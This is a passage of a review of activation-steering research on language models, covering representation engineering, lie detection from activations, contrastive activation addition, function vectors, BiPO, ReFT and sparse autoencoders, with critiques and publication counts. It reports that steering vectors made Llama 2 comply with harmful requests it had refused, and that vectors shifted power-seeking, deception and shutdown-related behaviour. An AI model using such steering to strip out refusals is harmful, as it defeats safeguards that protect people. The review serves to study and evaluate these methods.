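1. Put each example into a prompt that makes the model consider the concept. For truthfulness, the prompt shows a question with an answer and breaks off at "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is".
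2. Run the model and record the activation at the last token, where it is about to give its judgement.
3. Sort the examples into pairs, subtract one activation from the other in each pair, and scale every difference to the same length.
4. Find the line along which these differences vary most. Statisticians call it the first principal component, and Zou and colleagues call it the reading vector.
5. Score a new text by the dot product of its activation with the reading vector.

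Accuracy depends on the prompt. On scenarios that differ in how happy they would make someone, it fell greatly when the researchers gave the model the scenarios without the surrounding question.

Lying is a behavior, so it needs a different set-up. The researchers give the model the same text twice, once with an instruction to act as an honest person and once with an instruction to act as a dishonest one. They record the activations at every token of the response, subtract one set from the other, and reverse the sign of alternate differences.

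The toy example from the beginning of the report shows why the sign matters. Its two pairs had differences of (2,0,−1) and (2,0,1), where the first number represents the concept and the third is noise. Principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation. The average is (2,0,0), which leaves (0,0,−1) and (0,0,1), so the first principal component is the noise. Reversing the sign of the second difference gives (2,0,−1) and (−2,0,−1). Subtracting their average leaves (2,0,0) and (−2,0,0), so the first principal component is the concept. When the pairs are random, as they are by default for concepts, the signs are already mixed.

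Zou and colleagues describe the procedure as unsupervised, which is accurate except that it uses a few labelled examples. Principal component analysis finds a line but does not determine which end means "more truthful", so they used the labelled examples to set the sign and choose the layer. Between 5 and 128 examples usually sufficed. With so few, the method sometimes picked up a superficial difference between the examples instead of the intended concept, and a small fraction of runs scored far below the average.

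High accuracy does not prove that the model uses a direction. The researchers proposed three more tests: adding the direction should change the model's behaviour, removing it should hurt performance, and restoring it should recover that performance. They ran the first two on the happiness scenarios with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, comparing several ways of finding a direction. Logistic regression, a standard classifier, gave the most accurate direction, but adding it had little or no effect on the model's text. The difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate" predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. The difference in means did best overall, ahead of the principal component that the team used by default.

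### What the readings detected

The main detection test used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with one true answer per question. Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The researchers compared this with prompting the model to rate each answer's truthfulness on a seven-step scale, and with choosing the answer that had the highest LAT score. They ran LAT with three sets of examples, none taken from the test questions.

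| Llama 2 chat model | Standard scoring | Asking the model | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13 billion | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70 billion | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |

LAT beat standard scoring by a wide margin on all three models. Asking the model whether an answer is true is a fairer baseline because, like LAT, it tests for truth directly. LAT's advantage over this baseline almost disappeared on the 13-billion-parameter model but was 7 to 27 points on the other two.

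Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truth, and that low standard scores largely reflect dishonesty, with the models knowingly giving answers that they represent as false. The first conclusion is well supported, since directions from three sources of examples gave similar results. The second goes too far, because standard scoring measures how likely an answer is as text, and a popular misconception is likely text whatever the model represents as true. The gap shows that the activations contain information that standard scoring does not use, but does not show that the model lies.

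The reading vector for honesty distinguished held-out examples with an honest instruction from those with a dishonest one over 90% of the time. The team then built a lie detector by adding up the scores across 20 middle layers at each token, and tested it on Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model. In one scenario, the model played a student who had received a D− and could lie about it. When given more reason to lie, it claimed a B+, and the detector responded more strongly. But the detector also responded to phrases such as "say that I did better", where the model was only discussing a lie. Zou and colleagues gave only examples like these as evidence that the detector catches unprompted lies. They reported no error rate and left a fuller evaluation to later research.

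Readings of power were 72.5% accurate, compared with 85.0% for morality. The indicator for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, so it may have been detecting associations with violence rather than anything the model was about to do.

### What the control methods changed

The simplest way to control a model is to add the reading vector to its activations. Zou and colleagues saw it as a drawback that the vector pushes the activations in the same direction for every input, so they proposed two alternatives.

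The researchers compute a new contrast vector for each input. They run the input once with an instruction to be truthful and once with an instruction to be untruthful, and add the difference to the activations. They go through the chosen layers in order, recomputing the vector each time, because a change at one layer alters what the next one receives. This takes more than three times the usual computation.

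Low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA, pays that cost once, during training. It trains a LoRA until the model's activations, without any special instruction, end up where the contrast vector would have moved them. In simplified form, the training minimises the distance

‖h_LoRA − (h + αv)‖

where h is the original model's activation, v the contrast vector and h_LoRA the activation of the model in training. It is fine-tuning with activations as the target instead of text.

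The team tested all of these on the multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions with standard scoring. They drew the examples for the reading vector and LoRRA from Alpaca, an unrelated set of instructions.

| Control method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Activation addition (the team's variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
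| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 18.1 percentage points came from the contrast vector on the larger model. The reading vector, which is closest to what most people later meant by steering, gained 3.1 and 6.5 points. The contrast vector's gain is also partly due to prompting, because the method runs two prompts on every input and amplifies the difference between them. Zou and colleagues report that telling the model to be truthful did not raise the score, but their comparison includes no figure for that prompt.

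"Representation Engineering" tested power-seeking with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that records a player's reward, how much power it gains and how immorally it acts. It used LoRRA to train the Llama 2 chat models to play less power-seeking and less immoral characters. Over 30 games, the 7-billion-parameter model's power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while its reward barely changed. The 13-billion-parameter model's scores fell by similar amounts, from 105.4 to 99.9 and from 96.6 to 92.4. Training the larger model in the opposite direction had almost no effect, leaving its power score at 105.5. The reductions of 4% to 7% were reported without error ranges and came from a trained change to the weights, so they are weak evidence that adding a vector could restrain a power-seeking model.

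The results on harmful requests were larger. The team used a conditional operation:

h′ = h + sign(h·v)v

The intervention pushes the activation further in whichever direction it already leans, "harmful" or "harmless". When an attacker added a specially optimised string of nonsense to harmful instructions, Vicuna-13B, another open chat model, refused 16% of them without the intervention and 83% with it. The intervention also reduced the share of harmless instructions that the model followed when there was no attack, from 94% to 88%.

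The same tools could also stop a model from refusing harmful instructions. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model initially complied with none of 500 such instructions, but it complied with all of them after the researchers added a happiness vector.

The paper reports few checks for side effects. In one, on memorised text, subtracting a vector cut the share of famous quotations that a Llama 2 model completed word for word from 89.3% to 37.9%, while the model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%.

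### One direction from hundreds of questions

In December 2023 Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, or CAA. Panickssery was then named Nina Rimsky, so much of the literature cites the paper as "Rimsky et al." Alex Turner, who had led the work on activation addition, was a co-author. The team wanted to replace activation addition's single pair of prompts with hundreds, and to test the result on chat models already trained with RLHF.

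Each contrast pair is the same multiple-choice question, ending once in A and once in B. Both answers appear before the final letter, so the letter stands for a choice between them. When the researchers let the model continue past the letter, it typically generated a justification for that choice. To steer the model, they added the average difference in activations between the two versions at one layer, at every token after the user's prompt.

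They also gave the vectors for different behaviours the same length, so a strength of 1 means an equally large push for each.

They tested seven behaviours relevant to AI safety: siding with other AI systems over humans, corrigibility (accepting correction and changes from people), hallucination, preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, accepting shutdown, sycophancy and refusal. Most questions came from sets Anthropic had published, and GPT-4 wrote those for hallucination and refusal. They built each vector from 290 to 1,000 questions and kept another 50 for testing.

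The table shows the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model assigned to the answer matching the behaviour, with steering at a strength of 1 in either direction. The last two columns add a system prompt that asks for the behaviour. The paper's name for "accepting shutdown" is "survival instinct", although a high score means willingness to be switched off.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
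|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring reward now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

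Adding the vector raised six of the seven scores, some by more than 0.2. The seventh, sycophancy, fell slightly whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector, and the same happened on the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's claim that CAA consistently steers all the tested behaviours is therefore too strong for these questions.

The vector alone worked better than the prompt alone on four behaviours and worse on three. Using both worked better than the prompt alone on five. This supports the narrower claim that steering can add something to a prompt. How steering compares with prompting in general depends on the prompts, and these were only about a sentence each. The sycophancy prompt asked the model to be "an agreeable assistant that makes others feel good", which is a rather indirect way to ask it to put a user's opinion before the truth.

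Panickssery and colleagues concede that better prompts might have worked better, but see it as an advantage of CAA that it doesn't require searching for a good prompt. CAA does require hundreds of suitable questions and a search over layers and steering strengths, so it is less clear than they suggest that it saves effort.

### From letters to free text

Choosing between A and B is an artificial task, so the researchers also asked open-ended questions. One was whether people should eat only dessert. With the sycophancy vector at a strength of 2, the 7-billion-parameter chat model called it a great idea, and at −2 advised against it. GPT-4 rated such answers from 0 to 10 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The table gives the average ratings at a strength of 1 and those for a model the team fine-tuned on the same multiple-choice questions.

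| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siding with other AIs | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Corrigibility | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 | 6.49 | 7.28 |
| Hallucination | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Preferring reward now | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 | 3.50 | 6.16 |
| Accepting shutdown | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 8.86 | 8.80 |
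| Sycophancy | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Refusal | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.42 |

A vector made from single letters changed whole paragraphs, which is a real achievement. However, the size of the effect varied a great deal, and success on the multiple-choice questions did not predict it. Sycophancy had moved the wrong way on those questions but moved the right way in free text. The refusal vector had raised the probability of the refusing multiple-choice answer from 0.74 to 0.89, but at this strength it had no effect on the same model's free text.

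Fine-tuning had the larger effect on five of the seven behaviours. Panickssery and colleagues emphasise sycophancy, where the fine-tuned model's rating fell to zero, and describe this as a failure to generalise from multiple choice to free text. Their figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the training had not worked, because the fine-tuned model picked the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions, which is below chance. The researchers did not tune the training settings, and they acknowledge that better ones would shrink CAA's added benefit.

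The effects were small, and steering more strongly to increase them made the text worse. The team suspected that adding the vector at every token limits how strong the steering can be, and suggested adding it at fewer positions.

They also tested general knowledge with 570 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and concluded that steering did no significant harm. The unsteered 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. But the researchers had cut each question to two options, so random guessing would score 0.50. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, which removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. Most of the other changes were much smaller.

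### Why the recipe spread

CAA's vectors could be used to read a model's activations as well as to steer it. When the refusal vector was compared with the activations at each token of an answer, the similarity was positive for phrases such as "I cannot help" and negative for the words about hacking into a friend's account. A vector taken from layer 13 also steered the model when added at other layers, sometimes more strongly at earlier ones, though its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Vectors from the base Llama 2 model also worked on the chat version, so RLHF had apparently left part of the representation in place.

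The method was also easy to copy. It needs one subtraction, one average and one addition at a single layer, whereas inference-time intervention requires a search over attention heads and the contrast vector requires extra runs for every input. Panickssery and colleagues released their code under a licence that allows free reuse. With the code and the question sets, researchers could compare new methods with contrastive activation addition on chat models and on behaviours that safety researchers cared about. Panickssery and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2024 conference.

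Later researchers often used the method with a small change. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies it to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using the refusal questions, but adds the vector at every token position, including those in the prompt.

CAA became popular because it is simple, but its simplicity also limits it. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA does not account for how much the model already shows the behaviour in a given context. The same vector at the same strength can therefore have quite different results on two inputs. Averages over 50 questions hide such differences, and later re-tests found inputs on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

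## How many papers followed, who wrote them and what they tested

Bartoszcze and colleagues published a survey of representation engineering in February 2025, and so did Wehner and colleagues. Each group called its survey the first. Wehner and colleagues, whose survey later appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, drew on more than 130 papers and reported that over 100 had come out within the past year, or about two a week. They also recorded who had written the papers and what models and data they had used.

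### How the survey counted

Wehner and colleagues began by going through the papers that cited three 2023 papers, which introduced activation addition, inference-time intervention and representation engineering. They then searched for terms such as "activation steering" or "concept activation vectors" combined with "language model" or "neural network", and checked the references of the relevant papers they found. They searched in September 2024 and aimed for complete coverage only up to 31 August 2024. They added many later papers to the survey but left them out of the publication statistics, which cover 87 papers.

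To qualify, a paper had to identify how an already trained language model represents a concept, and then control the model's behaviour by changing its internal representations. This excludes work on image generators and work that only reads a concept from the activations, such as lie detection. It includes methods that change the weights to get the desired activations, as LoRRA does. The 87 papers therefore cover less than representation engineering as Zou and colleagues defined it, but more than activation steering.

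### Mostly new methods, on small open models

| What the survey recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Main aim of the paper | 60 improve the method, 22 apply it to a problem, 3 evaluate it |
| Authors | 58 papers by academics only, 19 by mixed teams, 8 by industry researchers only |
| Training of the models used | 164 experiments on models without RLHF, 65 on models tuned to human preferences |
| Size of the models used | mostly 3 to 10 billion parameters |
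| Examples used to find the concept | mostly 100 to 1,000 |

The first two rows each add up to 85, so two of the 87 papers are missing from both.

Sixty papers proposed improvements, while three set out to evaluate existing methods. People who propose a method usually choose the behaviours, the test data and the rival methods themselves, and they have more reason to tune their own method than the others. The field also lacked a common benchmark, and Wehner and colleagues concluded that it needed one. The sixty papers are good evidence that many different interventions can change many different behaviours, at least under conditions their inventors picked. But they are poor evidence about which method is best or how often a vector fails on questions its makers did not choose, and the three evaluation papers could add only a little.

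The choice of models was just as narrow. Nine of the ten most popular models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and eight of the ten were Llama models or derived from them. Models of this size suit university groups because they are cheap to run. Using the same few models makes results from different papers somewhat easier to compare, but a quirk of Llama could be mistaken for a general fact about language models.

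Whether the results carry over to larger models was mostly guesswork. Four papers had compared models of different sizes within one family, and none found a clear relationship between size and how well steering worked, which is mildly reassuring. But only one team in the survey, Anthropic's, had experimented on a proprietary, state-of-the-art model. Its work on the SAE features of Claude 3 Sonnet led to Golden Gate Claude. Outside researchers could not repeat that work because they had no access to Claude's activations.

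Most experiments also used models that had not gone through RLHF, unlike the chat models most people use. Two papers found that steering had larger effects on base models than on instruction-tuned ones, and two found no clear relationship. If the first two are right, steering would affect a commercial chatbot less than the typical experiment of this period suggested.

The number of examples could also distort comparisons between methods. Three papers found that steering improved with more examples, while a fourth, on an unsupervised method, did not. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger found that more complex interventions did worse than simple ones when data was scarce, but made better use of plentiful data. A ranking of methods at 200 examples might therefore reverse at 5,000, but most papers use between 100 and 1,000, so their results would not show the reversal.

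### From forum posts to conferences

Much of the early work appeared first on LessWrong, where researchers could publish results within days and argue about them in the comments. Contrastive activation addition is a typical example. LessWrong's list of posts tagged *Activation Engineering* shows that Panickssery posted experiments on steering sycophancy in July and August 2023. The paper on the method followed in December and appeared at the 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

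By 2025 steering was a regular topic at the large conferences. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) cites steering papers from the 2025 meetings of NeurIPS (machine learning), the ACM Web Conference and EMNLP (language processing). *DIAL* (2026) cites others from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 and from ACL in 2026.

Posts on LessWrong continued but drew less attention. The table covers posts from 2023 onwards that were listed under the tag on 22 September 2026. One post appears twice in that list, and the table counts it once.

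| Year | Posts | Median score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 47 | 442 |
| 2024 | 22 | 37.5 | 226 |
| 2025 | 17 | 10 | 104 |
| 2026 (to 22 September) | 29 | 7 | 55 |

Scores are the sum of readers' votes, and recent posts have had less time to collect them. Some of the posts have little to do with steering, so the rise in 2026 may not mean much. Even so, scores fell so much that interest on the forum probably faded. This doesn't necessarily mean people thought less of the method, since by then they could find the main results in conference papers.

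### Did steering grow faster than the field?

Machine-learning research as a whole was growing quickly in these years, so a rise in steering papers could be part of that growth. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, received 489 submissions in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, according to *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) counted 8,836 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2023 and 12,026 in 2024, a rise of 36%.

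Ostermann and colleagues provide the best data for separating the two. They searched the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS and at the main conferences on computational linguistics for words that indicate how the authors adapted a model. For NeurIPS they kept only abstracts that also contained "LLM" or "language". Adding the two sets of conferences together gives these totals:

| Word in the abstract | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023 to 2025 |
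|---|---|---|---|---|
| "steer" | 28 | 71 | 188 | 6.7 times |
| "prompt" | 764 | 1,313 | 1,795 | 2.3 times |
| "fine-tune" or "finetune" | 345 | 555 | 659 | 1.9 times |
| "adapter", "lora" or "peft" (cheap fine-tuning) | 111 | 187 | 246 | 2.2 times |

Steering grew about three times as fast as the alternatives, though from a much lower base. Even in 2025, more than nine abstracts mentioned prompting for each one that mentioned steering.

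Coakley and colleagues counted 3,218 papers at NeurIPS 2023, and *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) gives a figure of about 5,286 for 2025. Over the same two years, the number of NeurIPS papers with "steer" in the abstract rose from 6 to 60, or from about one in 540 to one in 90. It would have reached only about 10 if it had grown at the same rate as the conference, and about 16 if it had grown at the same rate as papers on prompting. So most of the increase came from growing interest in steering, rather than from the general growth of the conference or of language-model research.

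These figures are rough. The two NeurIPS totals come from different sources, which disagree on some other numbers (one counts 245 papers at ICLR in 2017, the other 198). The search for "steer" is even rougher. It found seven papers from 2020 and 2021, before Subramani and colleagues coined the term "steering vector", so it must include some papers that use the word for something else. It also misses papers on activation steering that never use the word in the abstract. And once "steering" became the usual name, authors who would earlier have written "editing" or "intervention" had a reason to use it, which would raise the count without any new research. These errors could change the growth rate a good deal, but they are unlikely to explain a tenfold rise at NeurIPS.

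### After the critical findings

Researchers had published serious doubts about steering by the middle of this period. In July 2024, Daniel Tan and colleagues published a study of how reliably steering vectors work. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark that compares steering with prompting and other simple methods. If these results had discouraged researchers, the number of papers should eventually have fallen.

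Output had not fallen by the end of 2025, when Ostermann and colleagues' count stops. But that count may miss much of any effect AxBench had, because conference papers lag behind the research. Papers for NeurIPS 2025 were submitted in May, four months after AxBench came out, and work on many of them must have started before it. Figures for 2026 would be a much better test, but there seems to be no full count for that year yet, and no published yearly series of citations to the original papers. It is therefore unclear whether output has fallen since 2025.

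New methods were still appearing in October 2026, including *First-Order Steering*, which translates changes to a model's weights into changes to its activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses an older method, building its vectors from the difference in means, which it describes as simpler and well supported.

The number of papers evaluating steering has risen since the survey. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites at least seven papers from 2025 and 2026 with titles about reliability, limits or side effects, more than twice the number of evaluation papers that Wehner and colleagues found in the whole literature up to August 2024. This count does not show what share of the field such papers make up, because a paper on side effects will naturally cite them. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), another paper from October, studies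 how steering affects a text's coherence.

Some papers still test steering only on small models. Also in October, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, proposed a way to filter incidental features such as topic and writing style out of a steering vector. They tested it on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, two of them from 2024, but their tests were otherwise broader than was usual in 2023. They compared the method with six other kinds of steering on four sets of tasks, including AxBench, and had 23 people rate some of the output. Their method beat the other six in all 12 combinations of model and task set.

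Their results also illustrate that a method's success in its own paper may be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. One of the six rivals was angular steering, which rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them, and which NeurIPS had selected for a spotlight in 2025. On a test of how well Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, expressed a chosen emotion, the unsteered model scored 19.7 out of 100. Angular steering raised the score to 22.3. Contrastive activation addition, which is two years older, raised it to 61.9, and the new method raised it to 80.1. Angular steering did about as badly on the other two models, again scoring far below contrastive activation addition.

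Angular steering may work well only on the kinds of tasks its inventors chose, or it may need settings that Xenos and colleagues did not try, although they tuned every method separately for each concept. They also had their own method to promote, as did most earlier researchers who compared steering methods.

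## New ways to find and apply steering vectors in 2024

Contrastive activation addition can give a model a tendency, such as sycophancy, but can't make it perform a task, such as translation. It takes its vector from a single answer letter, needs new questions for every behaviour and applies the vector with equal strength to every input. The main new methods of 2024, some of which first appeared late in 2023, were designed to remove these limits. Andy Arditi and colleagues also encouraged the field in 2024 by finding that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction. This suggested that a steering vector could control even a complex behaviour instilled by safety training.

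### Vectors that carry a task

A language model given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" will often continue with "slow", even though the prompt doesn't state the task. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the task itself, separate from the examples, in the model's activations.

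The researchers started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They averaged its activations at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added that average at layer 12 while the model processed a new word given without examples. The model then produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they searched for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

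1. For each head, average its output at the last token over prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model can no longer infer the task from them.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Do this for every head, average the rise over many tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest averages. In GPT-J the team kept 10 of 448.
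5. For the task of interest, add up the average outputs of those heads. The sum is the function vector.

They added the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
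|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The team tested only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples, so the scores measure how much of that ability the vector restores. Averaging whole activations, as in the first experiment, raised GPT-J's score without examples to only 9.5%. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J scored 46.1% with function vectors and Llama 2 scored 74.2%.

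Turner and colleagues could make GPT-2-XL mention a vector's content, but not follow a rule. A function vector makes the model apply a rule to a new input, such as giving a word's antonym. The vector cannot contain the answers, because it is the same for every word and each word has a different antonym, so later layers must produce them. Consistent with this, the effect drops sharply when the researchers add the vector in late layers. Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it. However, the tasks are all short and have one correct answer, and even among these, French translation worked poorly on the two larger models.

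Sheng Liu and colleagues published a related method, in-context vectors, in November 2023. They wanted to replace the examples in a prompt because examples take up space and their influence is hard to adjust. Each example pairs an input, such as a toxic sentence, with the desired output, such as a harmless version. They subtract the input's activations from the output's, find the main direction that the differences share, and add it at every layer. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (2024) tested both methods on seven tasks with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Both steered reasonably well on prompts similar to those used to make the vectors, and less well on prompts that differed more.

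*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracts function vectors from task prompts other than worked examples. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) proposes a way to choose the heads with one run of the model per prompt, instead of one run per head. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success with function vectors on Gemma 3, a family of Google models, when the prompt contained no examples.

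### Training a vector on whole answers

Panickssery and colleagues had reported that a model that keeps writing after the answer letter typically justifies that choice. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) found that it often does not, especially when the choice is unethical. One question asks whether to keep a buried gold deposit secret from the authorities. The researchers appended the letter for keeping it secret and added the wealth-seeking vector from contrastive activation addition, but the Llama 2 chat model still wrote that it could not recommend keeping the secret. When the model's text does not match the letter, its activation at the letter is a poor sample of the behaviour.

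Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), trains the vector on complete written answers. It adapts direct preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each training example has a question q, an answer r₁ that shows the target behaviour and an answer r₂ that shows the opposite. For any answer r, define

g(r) = log [ P(r | q, with dv added) / P(r | q) ]

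which is positive if steering makes the answer more likely. Here v is the steering vector and d is either +1 or −1. The loss for one example is

L = −log σ( dβ [ g(r₁) − g(r₂) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far steering may move the model from its original behaviour.

The vector v starts at zero, so both values of g also start at zero and the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and, after some training, adding v makes the target answer twice as likely and the opposite answer half as likely, the difference between the two values of g is log 4. σ then gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. Gradient descent changes only v, not the model's weights.

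At each step the algorithm picks d at random. When d is −1, it subtracts the vector, and the loss falls if the subtraction shifts the model toward the opposite answer. This trains the vector to work in both directions, which the cheese vector in the maze experiments did not.

The loss depends only on the gap between how likely the target answer is and how likely the opposite answer is. Cao and colleagues write that minimising the loss makes the target answer more likely and the opposite answer less likely, but the loss can also fall while both become less likely.

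GPT-4 rated the answers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 1 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Accepting a less helpful, harmless and honest goal | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Hallucination | 1.17 | 1.37 | 2.64 |

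These ranges were wider than those of contrastive activation addition at the same multipliers. The comparison is not quite fair unless the vectors are equally long, because the same multiplier changes the activations more with a longer vector. Adding the power and wealth vectors together raised the two scores to 2.67 and 2.30, more than either vector achieved alone.

The difference was largest on harmful requests. The model answered none of them when unsteered or when steered with the vector from contrastive activation addition, but it answered 73% with the BiPO vector. Subtracting the BiPO vector also cut the success rate from 16% to zero for attacks that append an optimised string of nonsense. These results are good evidence that answer letters were a bad source for this particular vector, but not that such vectors need gradient descent, since Zou and colleagues had already made a larger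 Llama 2 model comply with every harmful instruction by adding a happiness vector.

Cao and colleagues checked for side effects with 1,710 MMLU questions. The unsteered model scored 45.9%, and applying four of the vectors at strengths of 1 and −1 changed the score by at most half a percentage point. They did not report this check for the vector that made the model answer harmful requests.

### Fine-tuning activations instead of weights

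BiPO trains one vector to strengthen or weaken a behaviour. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, set out to replace LoRA for ordinary fine-tuning, on the grounds that activations already encode rich information and that changing them might take far fewer trained numbers than changing weights. They called the approach representation fine-tuning. Their main version, LoReFT, changes an activation h as follows:

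h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R contains a few mutually perpendicular unit directions, and Rh lists the readings of h along them. Wh + b lists the target readings, which the method computes from h itself. The bracket is the target readings minus the current ones, and Rᵀ turns this difference into a change to h. The part of h perpendicular to those directions does not change.

The connection with steering is easiest to see with a single direction u:

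h′ = h + u(w·h + b − u·h)

If training sets w equal to u, two terms cancel and the change is always bu, which is ordinary steering with strength b. If training sets w to zero, the reading becomes b, whatever it was before. In the toy example at the start of the report, ordinary steering by 3 raised a reading of 1 to 4, and it would raise a reading of 3 to 6. With w at zero and b at 4, both readings would become 4. LoReFT can learn either rule or something in between, so it can adjust the change to how strongly an input already shows a behaviour.

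The researchers train R, W and b by gradient descent to make the desired answers more likely, and keep the model's own weights frozen. They apply the change at several layers, but only to the first and last few tokens of the prompt. The table gives average accuracy for LLaMA-7B.

| Method | Trained numbers, as a share of the model's | Eight commonsense tests | Four arithmetic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
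| LoRA | 0.826% | 74.7% | 46.9% |
| LoReFT | 0.031% | 80.2% | 42.6% |

LoReFT did better than LoRA on commonsense questions with about 27 times fewer trained parameters, but worse on arithmetic. Wu and colleagues suggest that an edit to the model's representations of the prompt loses influence as the written-out solution gets longer. The commonsense lead was smaller over DoRA, a refinement of LoRA that scored 78.1% on LLaMA-7B and came within 1.4 points of LoReFT on the newer Llama 3. The team took the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of running those methods again.

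LoReFT also needed little data to teach a model to follow instructions. Training Llama 2 with it on 1,000 examples took 18 minutes on one graphics processor. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers better than those of an older OpenAI model 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a LoRA trained on about 64 times as much data.

Steering of this kind is close to fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues describe a simplified version of their method as LoRA applied directly to activations. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) counts about 33,000 trained parameters in an intervention with four directions on 4,096-dimensional activations, eight times as many as in a single steering vector and its strength.

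A trained intervention is also harder to interpret than a difference in means. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may create new causal pathways in the model instead of using existing ones. LoReFT's success on a task is therefore weak evidence that the original model represented the task along the directions LoReFT learned.

### Features found without labels

All these methods begin with examples of something the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead starts from ordinary unlabeled text and produces a large dictionary of directions that researchers can search afterwards. Until 2024, researchers had trained SAEs mainly on small models. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic.

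An SAE takes an activation x from the model and computes a value for each feature:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive value. The SAE then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its value:

x̂ = b₀ + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts eᵢ, dᵢ and the constants to minimise

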